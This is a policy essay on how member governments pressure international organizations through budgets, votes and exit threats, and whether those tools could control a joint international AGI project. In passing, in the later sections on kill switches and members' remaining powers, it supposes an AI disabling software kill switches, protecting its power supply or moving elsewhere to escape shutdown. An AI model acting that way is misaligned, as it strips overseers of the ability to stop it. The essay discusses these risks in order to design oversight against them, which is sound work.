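The United States announced in 1995 that it would leave UNIDO, the UN's industrial agency, complaining that the agency was ineffective and duplicated other agencies' work. UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget as a result. It cut staff and restructured, and its director-general tried to win the Americans back, but they stayed out. The reforms did persuade Britain and Germany to remain, though Britain left in 2012, and Denmark and Switzerland promised more voluntary funding.

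Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude in their brief for United Nations University that exit alone rarely triggers deep reform. A departing member can probably expect not much more than what happened at UNIDO. The organization made real savings under pressure, but the government that had applied the pressure had left and could no longer influence what came next.

### What leaving costs

Leaving also damages the country that leaves. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) links withdrawal to worse political risk ratings and lower investor confidence. Other governments also become less likely to sign treaties with the country or elect it to a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The researchers' explanation is that joining an organization is a public promise, and a country that breaks one promise may break others.

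The material losses from leaving seem to be small. The researchers tested this on economic organizations, which make up more than half the total, and found that the average departing state lost little. Governments tend to leave when they can absorb the loss, and they may find substitutes for what the organization provided.

These averages may not apply to the United States. It has a permanent seat on the Security Council, so it cannot lose an election for a temporary one. It also has less reason to worry about its reputation than small countries that depend on foreign investment. A powerful member's threat to leave is therefore easier to believe, and other members have fewer ways to discourage it from leaving.

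### Do departures spread, or destroy the organization?

Most withdrawals involve one country with its own complaint. When withdrawals cluster, the cause is often a wider upheaval. Germany, Italy, Japan and their allies left several bodies before the Second World War, and the Soviet Union and its allies did the same between 1949 and 1952.

Departures by powerful members are more likely to spread. After Britain left UNIDO in 2012, eight countries followed within five years, including France, Belgium and New Zealand. But members may leave around the same time simply because they dislike the same thing. Several countries left the International Whaling Commission after it agreed to a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, but they were reacting to the vote more than to one another. A difficult exit can even discourage other members from leaving. After Britain voted to leave the European Union,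 support for integration rose in other member states.

The 2024 study looked at whether withdrawals lead to an organization's death. It covered 532 bodies from 1909 to 2014. An organization counted as dead if it dissolved its secretariat, fell below three members or went ten years without a full meeting. By this definition 136 died, not counting bodies that merged or had a successor. Only 7 percent of the deaths came after any member had withdrawn.

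The researchers then estimated how a withdrawal announced in one year affected an organization's risk of death in the next, allowing for its size, region and purpose and for the world wars. Withdrawals in general made no clear difference, even when several countries left together. But they estimated that the departure of a founding member multiplied the risk about fivefold, with a margin of error from roughly 1.4 to 20 times. Since fewer than 1 percent of organizations died in an average year, even a fivefold increase leaves the risk at around 4 percent.

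Founders may also leave because an organization is already failing. The United States and Brazil left the International Tin Council, which tried to support the price of tin, by not signing a new agreement in 1982. By then new technology had cut demand for tin, and producers outside the council were adding to the supply. The council could not stop prices from collapsing in 1985, and it closed in 1990. It would probably have failed even if both countries had stayed.

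More surprisingly, the study found that organizations were less likely to die after an economically powerful member left. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the shock can prompt reform or unite the remaining members. But their estimate implies the risk of death falls almost to zero, which in this kind of model usually means no organization in the data died in the year after such a departure. This suggests that these departures seldom kill an organization quickly, but it doesn't show that they help it. Five of the 51 organizations that powerful members left did eventually die.

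The study also finds that organizations whose former members rejoined tended to survive longer. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because a country can only rejoin an organization that still exists.

One of the five organizations that died, the International Bauxite Association, does show that losing a crucial member can end an organization. Australia, which produced 30 percent of the world's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, announced in 1991 that it would leave. Other important members left too, money ran short, and the association dissolved. A producers' group needs members that control much of the supply. An organization whose work depends on one member's physical assets is similarly vulnerable to that member leaving, whereas a health agency can lose its largest donor and keep working with less money.

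### Threats to leave

Governments threaten to leave much more often than they leave, and a threat can work on its own. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas give two American threats from 2018 as examples. The United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union and won higher delivery fees. It also threatened to leave NATO, whose other members then moved faster towards spending 2 percent of GDP on defence. The NATO case is less clear, because the allies had a strong reason of their own to spend more. They had set that target in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea.

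In a 2023 article, the two researchers studied when threats achieve reform. They have since called the conditions for success "quite nuanced", and they cite the article for the point that important states do not always get their way. They also cite it on what governments would give up by leaving, which limits who can make a believable threat. A government that needs the organization's loans or inspectors cannot easily convince anyone that it will leave. Governments also lose credibility if they threaten too often.

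Research on regional organizations gives a somewhat different picture. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) count more than 120 threats to leave and more than 50 actual exits since 1945. Their data, described in *International Organizations in Turbulent Times*, cover 73 bodies. COMESA, a trade bloc in eastern and southern Africa, has lost several members, while ASEAN in South-East Asia has lost none. A book on the same data, *Exit Threats in Regional International Organizations*, links threats to governments' inability to exert influence or win majority votes, which resembles disagreement with the majority more than drift.

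Panke and colleagues used exploratory case studies to find out how regional bodies responded. Stronger pressure made a difference, but whether a body changed, and in which direction, also depended on outside events and on how power and preferences were distributed among its members. Bodies that did change often became stronger. This is good news for anyone worried about their survival, but if the government that made the threat thought the body had too much power, it got the opposite of what it wanted.

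### How many threats do governments carry out?

In the United Nations University brief, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say that governments do not carry out about 90 percent of their threats. In the December 2025 interview, Vabulas said 80 percent, which doubles the chance that a government will carry out a threat, from one in ten to one in five. The regional figures suggest that the chance could be higher still. If each of the 50 exits had followed one of the 120 threats, governments would have carried out about 40 percent of the threats. The true share is probably lower, because some governments may have left without threatening first.

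The share of threats that states carry out depends heavily on what counts as a threat. Suppose a president says in five speeches that the country may leave an organization, and the country then leaves. The share is 20% if each speech counts as a threat and 100% if the whole dispute counts as one. Some researchers may also include a remark by a minister or an opposition leader, while others require an official statement.

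Judging by the numbers, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count threats quite broadly. If each of their 387 withdrawals had followed a single threat, and 10 percent of threats led to withdrawal, there would have been almost 3,900 threats, or about seven per organization. The regional data contain fewer than two per organization. Either the global count includes many more minor statements, or many withdrawals came without any threat, in which case the total number of threats would be smaller.

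Researchers also have to decide how to classify a country that has given notice but not yet left. Vabulas counted the September 2025 announcement by Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger that they were leaving the International Criminal Court as a threat, because the one-year waiting period had not ended. The 2024 study of organizational death dated each withdrawal from its announcement, because other members start to react then. Both choices are sensible, but the same event counts as a threat under the first and a withdrawal under the second.

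These averages are a poor guide for a secretariat deciding whether to take a threat seriously. The American notice to the postal union deserved more attention than a hostile speech because it had a fixed date and a specific demand.

### How far the evidence goes

These studies offer only weak evidence that a government can control an international organization fairly effectively, and with little harm to itself, by threatening to leave.

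Governments are more likely to make threats when they have something to bargain with, so the success rate of past threats, if anybody could measure it reliably, would overstate what a typical government could achieve. A tactic that worked for the largest importer of foreign parcels may fail for a small country, or for that same importer in an organization that can manage without it.

Looking only at departures creates the opposite bias. Suppose 100 governments threaten to leave. Thirty win a concession and stay, fifty stay without one, and twenty leave. A study of departures would include only the last twenty and miss all thirty successes. Exit seems to achieve so little partly because governments whose threats work have no need to leave.

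Some successful threats also leave no public record. An ambassador may privately warn an executive head that a proposal would put the country's membership at risk, and the head may drop the proposal. Researchers who rely on news reports would miss both the threat and its result.

The biggest gap in the data is whether secretariat staff became more obedient. The data record only whether a country left, whether it returned and whether the organization survived. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say they wish they had been able to examine how organizations adapt to departures. Many governments were not trying to control the staff anyway. Good Authority's *Brexit isn't all that special. Here's why nations leave international organizations* notes that governments often withdraw to placate voters and interest groups at home, as President Carter did when the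 United States left the ILO.

Pressure may make a secretariat harder to control. Duck of Minerva's *How international organizations can resist political shocks* (2022) describes how staff publicly shame the hostile government, build alliances with friendly states and campaign groups, and professionalize their fundraising so that they depend less on any one member. Debre and Dijkstra, whose work the 2024 study cites, found that organizations with large secretariats are more likely to survive because they cope better with outside pressure. A failed threat may therefore leave a secretariat with more allies and more independent funding.

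### The order to leave 66 bodies

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, in addition to the WHO and UNESCO. According to Hacking But Legal's *America Exits 66 International Organizations* (2026), 31 of the 66 bodies were linked to the UN.

The order was unprecedented, but it covered few of the formal intergovernmental organizations to which the United States belonged. Good Authority counts only six among the 66 bodies listed, out of about 90. They include the International Tropical Timber Organization and a study group on lead and zinc. Most of the other non-UN bodies are forums, coalitions, funds and programmes. The UN part lists four regional economic commissions as separate entries. It also includes United Nations University, which published von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's brief. The university has no member states, so the United States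 could not formally withdraw from it.

Six is still a lot, given that the United States had left only 18 formal organizations in its history and never more than two in one year.

In some respects the order fits the historical pattern. American positions on climate, human rights and arms control have moved away from those of most other countries, and American power has declined relative to China's. Both changes make withdrawal more likely. Governments also tend to leave several organizations at once during geopolitical upheaval.

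The US departure from 66 bodies looks much less like a bargaining tactic. The State Department called the bodies wasteful, mismanaged and "captured by interests advancing agendas contrary to our own", which mixes complaints about management with ordinary political disagreement. A secretariat that wanted to keep the United States as a member could not tell from this what to change. The administration also stayed in the UN, NATO and the World Bank, where it has the most influence and a threat to leave would carry the most weight. Carnegie Endowment (2026) sorts the administration's approach to international organizations into retreat, rebellion, replacement and reform. Most of the 66 departures belong under retreat.

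The record therefore gives little reason to expect major reforms in these bodies. If the usual rate applied, the United States would rejoin about three of the six formal organizations, perhaps after a decade or more. Few of the six are likely to close because the United States left. This is probably true even of the timber and metals bodies. Several commodity organizations did close after a powerful member left, but they had tried to manage prices or supply, and a body that mainly collects statistics can work without every large producer or consumer.

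Money is a more immediate problem. IDDRI's *The United States' withdrawal from international organizations* (2026) warns that the secretariat of the UN climate convention could face a budget shortfall of around 22 percent. The remaining members could cover the gap or let the secretariat shrink, as UNESCO's and the WHO's members mostly did.

The remaining members may also find it easier to agree after a state leaves. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the American departure from the WHO helped the other members conclude a pandemic treaty that might have been impossible with the United States taking part. This is hard to test because negotiations had already been going on for years. But if they are right, the departure gave the majority more freedom to do what the United States opposed.

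The order gives the United States even less control over the UN's regional commissions. They draw on the UN's regular budget, so the United States will still owe a share of their costs after it stops attending. To close them or change what they do, it would have to persuade the governments that outvoted it before.

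## Would these tools work on a body holding decisive AI?

No joint AI project exists yet, so no government has had to rein one in. But several groups have published plans for one that cover money, votes and staff in enough detail to test the six tools against. The hardest case is a project whose AI could prevail over any single member that opposed it.

### Three designs for a joint AI project

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the body that would concentrate the most power in one place. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do. The consortium would be the only institution allowed to train AI above a set amount of computation, and member states would ban such training everywhere else. Its staff would work in a highly secure facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, on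 computers cut off from the internet. They would sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison, and the consortium would vet their findings before sharing them even with researchers from member states.

*Taking control* (2023), a related policy paper, says that MAGIC would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. But the MAGIC proposal has no rules for voting, setting the budget or leaving. The secretariat would hold the models, the computers and most of the information. Members would still have to work out how to give it orders.

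"CERN for AI" plans take their name from the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. One of them, *Building CERN for AI*, comes from CFG, a European think tank. Under this plan, a board of political representatives from member states would appoint the executive director and could replace them. Each country's share of the votes could depend partly on how much it had invested. The board would approve major steps such as a large expansion and get a report from management every three months, but it would stay out of daily work. Two boards of independent experts would advise it, and one of them would also carry out internal audits. CFG, then known as ICFG, had earlier asked for a budget of €35 billion over three years. In a report for the think tank, Pataki, Reddel and Juijn proposed one central site for researchers and one to five separate sites for computers.

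The third design copies Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would give the United States 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Eight other founders would share 15 percent: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that matter to chip production (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The project would pay one or more AI companies to build the system, so its secretariat would be fairly small. Forethought describes the design as a work in progress and expects many specifics to be wrong.

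### The nearest bodies in December 2026

In July 2026, 29 countries, including China, Russia and Indonesia, signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Its aims, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), are to promote international cooperation on AI and its governance, and do not include building AI. The EU's RAISE scheme collects pledges of AI tools and computing capacity for scientists, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026).

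The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) comes closer. Seven European governments and the European Commission launched it on 2 December as a non-profit research laboratory. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) puts its initial funding at more than €1 billion. The participating countries also plan to provide it with 100 million hours of processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 AI chips running continuously. Its legal form still needs approval, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

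EFAI is a long way from decisive capability. It has about 3 percent of the sum in the CERN for AI plan, and because it is committed to open science, others could use much of what it discovers. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, apparently most of the initial money. If private partners continue to provide most of the funding, governments will influence the laboratory more through processor time than through cash.

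### What each tool depends on

Each tool works only if the body needs something from its members. A joint AI project would probably need its members most while it was still buying computing power, and least once its AI earned enough to pay for more.

| Tool | What gives it force | While members pay for computing | Once the system pays its own way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing the budget | Need for members' money | Slows the project but leaves staff to choose the cuts | Weak |
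| Withholding dues | Need for members' money | Strong for the largest funders | Weak |
| Earmarking | Need for members' money | Can start a piece of work but not confine a general-purpose model | Weak |
| Votes and capital | Staff who obey the board, and need for new capital | Strong if the board knows what the staff are doing | Depends on obedience alone |
| Threatening to leave, or leaving | A body that loses more than the leaver does | Strong for the United States and chip suppliers | Weak for almost everyone |

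They all take time as well, and AI may not leave governments much of it.

### Money before and after the system earns

The most advanced AI is so expensive that the body would depend heavily on members' money at first. In November 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Even the CERN for AI budget is nearly €12 billion a year, more than five times what the WHO plans to spend. A government that paid half the bills and then stopped could force the project to cancel its next order of chips. The WHO can still be useful on a smaller budget, but an AI project that stops buying computers while competitors carry on will fall behind, so its director would have a strong reason to negotiate.

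But withholding money would still be a blunt tool, because managers could choose what to cut, as they could during the WHO's freeze. They might protect the largest training run and cut safety testing, which would make a worried government's problem worse. With earmarking, a member could pay for a model that designs medicines, but if the model is general-purpose, the grant wouldn't stop it from being good at other things. Research funded for one purpose can also serve another. CFG gives the example of advances in AI cybersecurity that somebody could turn into tools for attack.

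Founders might also give up some of this leverage on purpose. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* credits CERN's treaty with giving it stable, long-term funding, which has let its projects run for decades. The founders of an AI project with long contracts for computers and power will want the same security. If members promise the money by treaty, they cannot easily freeze it later, and a government that withholds its share will be in breach, as the United States is at the UN.

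Anthropic's accounts also give some idea of how fast income from AI can grow. The company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. That quarter's income was about four times the WHO's two-year budget of $4.2 billion. Losing a contribution the size of the American one to the WHO would have little effect on a secretariat with that income.

A joint project in Anthropic's position would still need outside money, though, so its members would still have leverage. Anthropic made an operating loss in the same quarter, and its spending commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. The members would lose most of their leverage when revenue covered the cost of the next generation of computers, which Anthropic's $17 billion a quarter did not do.

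Under the CERN for AI plan, the secretariat might stop needing members' money just as its models became too dangerous to share. The project would publish its early models for anyone to use, and later license riskier ones to selected companies. It would keep models that posed extreme security risks to itself and sell access to them, which CFG says could bring in more than the programme costs.

Under the Intelsat-style design, money would flow from the project to its members, who would receive profits in proportion to what they had invested. A government that had come to rely on that income would probably be slower to complain about the project. Members would formally keep control, because the board could still vote on how the project spent its revenue. But the staff would no longer need members' money, so the board would have to rely on their sense of duty to follow its vote.

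### Whether staff would obey a vote

None of the secretariats described in earlier sections openly refused a clear vote of its members, which is a good reason not to assume that an AI project's staff would. But those secretariats depended on their members for money, and a dismissed director-general would have had no means of staying in office. An executive director who controlled decisive AI might be able to stay despite being dismissed.

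Poor information is a more likely problem than open defiance. The CERN for AI board would get quarterly reports, and a laboratory might train and start using a new model between two of them. MAGIC's scientists would work in separate compartments, so even most of the staff would not see the whole programme. The World Bank's staff had far less reason for secrecy, yet they gave its directors an incomplete account of the Narmada dam. CFG would give the board independent advisers so that it did not have to rely on the staff, but notes that they would also need to see enough of the work.

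Contracting adds another layer of delegation. In the Intelsat-style project, the board would instruct the secretariat, which would instruct a company, whose engineers would train the model. Intelsat had a similar arrangement, in which COMSAT, a private American company, managed the satellite system for its first 15 years, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Other members had votes throughout, but they gave instructions to a company that the American government had created.

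The same design could leave the smaller members with very little say. Companies could buy some of the 23 percent of shares on offer to later investors, but would get no votes. If companies bought all 23 percent and only the other shares counted in a vote, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 shares, or 67.5 percent, just over two-thirds. The main text of Forethought's proposal would still require the consent of two-thirds of the founders for a major decision, but the draft treaty attached to it mentions only two-thirds of the votes. Under that wording, the United States could decide everything alone. Even a perfectly obedient secretariat would not help the other members, because their dispute would be with the majority shareholder.

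### What happens when a member leaves

Suppose Canada, one of the eight smaller founders in the Intelsat-style design, objects to how the project is using its AI and leaves. The eight would own less than 2 percent each on average, so the project would lose little capital. Canada would lose its vote and its part in decisions about deploying new models. It could still buy restricted access to the AI if it trained no advanced models of its own, and it would have the members' promise not to use the AI to violate its sovereignty. But it would no longer have a seat from which to check that they kept that promise. If it started a rival project, it would lose these benefits too, and members would stop all AI-related trade with it.

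If a member stopped paying, an AI that had already been trained would be as capable as before, whereas the WHO shrank when the United States left.

Most governments could not replace the AI access they would give up by leaving the body. No middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes how quickly a country can lose access to another country's models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of its two most advanced models, less than two weeks after the company had extended access to one of them to institutions in fifteen partner countries. Washington later lifted the restriction. A government that would depend on such access after leaving cannot easily convince the other members that it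 will leave.

A few members could still credibly threaten to leave. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines are essential for making advanced chips, so its departure could matter far more than its shareholding suggests. That threat would be strongest while the project was expanding, because the chips it had already installed would keep working. If the United States left, it would withdraw half the capital and could also keep the half of the computers on its territory, and with them the AI capability. Forethought worries that Washington might seize the data centres once the project had built AGI, and suggests technical safeguards against this.

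### Whether there would be time

At UNESCO, serious management reform began almost three years after the United States left. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, a government that left a joint project today and waited as long as the United States did would see reform begin in late 2029, well after the AI it was worried about arrived.

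Other researchers expect more time. Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040, which would leave room for several attempts at reform. But in the same debate, which Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. A method of control with a one in five chance of failing would be too unreliable for something this dangerous.

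A narrow demand can work faster, as it did at the postal union, whose members changed its rates within a year. A demand not to train models above a certain size could be equally narrow, so a joint project might settle it just as quickly. But a year is a long time at the current pace of AI development. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports one EU envoy's estimate of the time left to close the gap in AI, and a standard one-year notice period would use up most of that time.

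Intelsat's founders postponed the final terms, which would be risky with a body holding decisive AI. In 1964 the other members accepted interim terms that gave the United States about 60 percent of the votes, in return for a promise to renegotiate. The final agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40 percent. The other members lost some influence by waiting nine years, but a satellite network could not overpower them in the meantime. Forethought's draft treaty uses the same arrangement, with final terms due five years after the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. The project could therefore stop needing its members several years before they finish bargaining over their rights.

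### What governments would still control

The tools considered so far are those that governments have already used on international bodies, but governments have others. Computers need buildings, electricity and cooling, all of which are in some country. A government can cut the power to a data centre on its soil or send in the police without a vote or help from the staff. This is the best reply to the argument that members would be helpless, but it holds only as long as the AI cannot protect its power supply or run somewhere else.

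But this power belongs mainly to the hosts. A European project would have at most five computing sites, so most members would have none. If MAGIC were in Singapore, the Singaporean police could shut it down, while the United States and China would need Singapore's help or a military operation. A host can also use its position for its own benefit. The American order of June 2026 concerned a private company, but it shows that a government with authority over AI developers will sometimes use that authority without waiting for its allies to agree.

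Members could also threaten to withhold chips, close their markets or, in the extreme, attack the data centres. Forethought lists such threats among the ways other countries might push the United States into a joint project, but they would be less useful against the project once it existed. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that other countries could credibly threaten a single nation that led in AI, but would find it harder to threaten a consortium of governments. The consortium would have more military power, might include the whole chip supply chain, and would face fewer potential adversaries. So founders who recruit all the important countries remove much of the outside pressure that might have restrained the project.

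Members acting together would have a better chance than one alone. A project that could defeat any single member might still lose to a coalition that controlled the power stations and chip factories. But the coalition would have to agree to act, and divided members often fail to do so.

The staff are a further check. They are citizens of member states, whose governments could recall them or forbid them to work for the project, and many would probably refuse to help threaten their own country. In the early years this could matter more than money, because skilled AI researchers are hard to replace. It would matter less if the project succeeded in building AGI, which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. That would include most of the staff's own work.

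Rival projects would help too, because a dissatisfied member could take its money elsewhere. Intelsat had a near-monopoly for more than a decade. Then domestic and regional satellites and fibre-optic cables took some of its business and forced it to lower its prices. A European CERN for AI would have American and Chinese competitors from the start. But both MAGIC and the Intelsat-style design require members to ban rival training, in order to end the race and let the project slow down when a system looks dangerous. The more fully such a ban works, the less a member can gain by leaving.

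Finally, there may never be a single body that holds decisive AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues sort possible futures by how fast AI advances and how far the best systems stay ahead of cheaper ones. If progress is fast and the gap is large, a single company or small group holds advanced AI that others cannot easily copy. They think a position in the chip supply chain would be most valuable in that future. If cheaper systems stay nearly as good, a joint project will be an expensive laboratory with many competitors, and budget votes and threats to leave should work on it about as well as they have on the UN agencies. Members might not find out in time which kind of project they had founded, because its staff would know first how capable the newest model was.

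## What members would have to secure in advance

Members of a joint AI project may be unable to correct it once it earns its own money and holds decisive AI. Its charter therefore needs to include controls they can use without the secretariat's help. Members would have to agree on these controls while the project still depends on their money and chips.

### Where the computers stand

A host government can seize whatever is on its soil, and the other members could not get it back by withholding dues or leaving. American officials faced this problem with atomic plants in 1946. That year, a panel chaired by David Lilienthal that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could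 make material for bombs.

The panel accepted that this authority could not defend a plant against the country around it. It therefore wanted the charter to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would gain no advantage over the others. The seizure would also warn the other governments, and keeping stockpiles small would limit what the government gained. The plan was never tested, because Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present it to the UN, amended it and the Soviet Union rejected the amended version, according to the introduction to Acheson's letter in *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946).

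A joint AI project could spread its data centres in the same way. Forethought would put half the computing power in the United States and half in the other founding countries. If the eight other founders divided their half equally, each would have about 6 percent of the total, so they could match the United States only by acting together. Limiting any host to a quarter of the computing power would protect them better, but the project would lose some of the cheap electricity that makes the United States attractive.

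The analogy with atomic plants has limits. A country that seized a uranium plant would still have had to build bombs, giving others time to respond, but one that seized a data centre holding a trained model could start using the model almost at once, and could copy it. Violations would also be harder to detect, because the same AI chips can do harmless or dangerous work. Under the 1946 plan, any national uranium mine would have been illegal, so inspectors would not have had to work out its purpose. The plan also protected the authority's property from governments, but if the secretariat itself became the threat, spreading its computers across many countries could make them harder to switch off.

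The charter must therefore also say who can lawfully shut the computers down. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), the satellite body's permanent treaty, provided for an agreement with the host country on privileges and immunities. If an AI project's data centres had similar immunity, the host's police might have no legal right to enter. The charter should waive immunity for an emergency shutdown and name the officials who can order one.

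Forethought would give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres, although its draft treaty text omits the switches. They should cut the electricity directly, because the project's staff or its AI could disable a switch that relied on the project's software. Members should also send their own engineers to test the switches.

Members can also get some control from the supply of electricity and chips. The project could buy electricity from the host's grid and keep only limited backup, and suppliers could deliver chips in instalments. If chips needed a regularly renewed licence to run, members could also stop those already installed, but whoever issued the licences would have a veto. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that revoking licences or slowing chips remotely should require authorization from several governments, with no single country or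 vendor in control.

### Who can run or copy the model

Intelsat's board could dismiss its Director General for cause without asking anyone else. An AI project's board would need the same power. A dismissed director would also have to lose access automatically to the AI's weights, the files that make up the trained system, or the dismissal might have no effect.

Members could also share custody of the weights. Forethought suggests encrypting the weights and giving each of the nine founders a part, so that unlocking the model would take two-thirds of them, or six. This stops any office from running the model alone, but somebody can copy the complete files once the founders unlock it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that building a large model takes many teams and leaves many people with access to its weights.

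*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train and run a model without putting it together in one place. Each participant holds only some of its layers. To stop anyone from collecting the rest over time, the software regularly applies a random mathematical transformation to one part and the reverse transformation to the next. The two cancel out, so the model works as before, but parts copied at different times no longer fit together. Repairing a mismatched copy took at least 60 percent as much training data as starting again. Answers took only 3 percent longer with a transformation every 30 seconds.

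That is promising, but the tests used models with about half a billion and one billion parameters, tiny by current standards. The method also assumes that an attacker controls only a small fraction of the computers, and a member hosting half of them would break that assumption. The project could restrict each member to one section of the model, but then any member could stop the model by switching off its section, unless others held duplicates.

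Shared custody can also undermine the balance the 1946 panel wanted. If every founder had to agree before the model could run, a host that seized a data centre would leave the others with computers but no usable AI. With a six-of-nine rule, the other eight could still unlock the model and run it elsewhere.

### A copy for members that leave

A right to take a copy of the weights would make a member's threat to leave much stronger and help the departing country defend itself. But that country could remove the safeguards from its copy, sell the copy or have it stolen. Members would also have a reason to leave as soon as the project finished a powerful model, since they could take a copy and stop paying. If all nine founders did so, there would be nine separately held copies instead of one closely guarded system.

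Intelsat's founders faced a milder version of this problem. Their 1964 terms, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), let every member use inventions and technical data from the joint contracts free of charge for work on the satellite system. The terms excluded anything about launchers, which Forethought notes could also carry nuclear missiles. A member could leave on three months' notice, but it still had to pay its share of existing contracts, and its stake passed to the other members.

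An AI charter could make a similar exception for the most dangerous technology. A departing member might get an older model that independent evaluators considered safe to share, guaranteed access to newer ones, and a continuing right to inspect the project. These terms would give the member less bargaining power than a copy of the newest model would, but handing out copies of a system that could overpower a state seems too dangerous.

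### Permission that runs out

When members deadlock, the staff keep whatever authority they already have, as the UN inspectors in Iraq did. A charter can reverse this by making the project's authority to train more powerful models expire every year or two unless members renew it.

Intelsat's interim terms had no expiry date. Members meant to replace them by 1 January 1970 but took three years longer, and the United States kept its majority in the meantime. European governments had accepted that majority because they expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. A lead in AI might grow instead, so smaller members should not count on getting better terms later.

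Expiry dates also help members extract concessions by threatening to block renewal. At the World Bank, a few shareholders used one to remove a climate target that most directors supported. Letting only the authority for new training lapse would be safer, because a dispute would not then switch off AI that hospitals or power companies were already using. The lapse would also have to be enforced in practice, for example through the chip licences, because staff who had stopped obeying the members could ignore a date in a treaty.

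### A vote at each stage

Budget votes are a poor way to control what an AI can do, because managers choose where to spend the money. Members could instead vote before each large increase in capability. The 1946 panel had a similar idea. The international authority it proposed might have had to certify that it controlled the world's uranium before starting certain other work, and the United States would have handed over its secrets in stages.

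*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that AI developers notify an independent assessor before any training run above a set amount of computation, and that evaluators test the model both during and after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a treaty limiting AI capabilities would depend above all on claims that third parties can verify, and that governments could set up a shared authority to check them.

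The weak point is deciding when a stage has ended. Staff could split one large run into several smaller ones, or improve a finished model without another large run. A model might also gain a dangerous ability between two tests. Members will be tempted to approve the next stage because they have already paid for the last, so the charter should state in advance which test results would stop the project.

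### Auditors who report to members

Outside audits were among the more successful tools in earlier disputes, notably at UNESCO. An AI project would need auditors whom members appoint and pay, and who report to every member at the same time. The auditors should be able to start an investigation without the board's consent, which the World Bank's Inspection Panel cannot do.

Under Intelsat's interim terms, the company that managed the satellites had to give any representative on the governing committee the information needed to do their job. Members also nominated technicians who helped assess designs. The company could reject a technician, a power that an AI secretariat should not have over its auditors.

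Secrecy is a harder problem, because auditors who see everything can leak secrets. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by Britain's AI Safety Institute, the company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The institute tested a model without seeing its weights, Anthropic did not see the institute's test data, and either could refuse any computation. The trial used public data and GPT-2, an old public model, so it showed that the procedure works but not that it can protect real secrets. A secretariat with the same right of refusal could block tests that might embarrass it.

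Good auditors may be hard to find. The 1946 panel thought a body that only policed others would attract weaker staff than one that also did research, so it wanted the same people to do both. That made sense for inspecting national laboratories, but an AI project's auditors would be checking their own employer. Experts lent by members for a few years at a time would be better, even if they knew the systems less well.

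### Limits on what the project can keep

Freezing budgets and withholding dues stop working once a body can fund itself from its own income. Intelsat's interim terms largely kept it from doing so. Members paid for the satellites in proportion to their shares, and customers' charges covered running costs and repaid members' capital. Any surplus left after setting aside a reserve went to the members.

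Suppose an AI project earned $60 billion in a year, spent $35 billion on running costs and put $5 billion in reserve. It would return the remaining $20 billion to its members and have to ask them for the money to build its next data centre. The charter would need to define running costs strictly, because managers could otherwise count new computers as maintenance. It should also cap the reserve.

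Intelsat also had a check on new capital. If members' contributions were going to exceed $300 million, all of them had to meet before the governing committee could decide. But that meeting could only make recommendations. An AI charter should give the members' meeting a binding vote.

### How Intelsat divided the votes

In 1964 the United States had 61 percent of Intelsat's votes, fifteen European members had 30.5 percent, and Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 percent. Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Important ones, such as budgets and large contracts, needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points.

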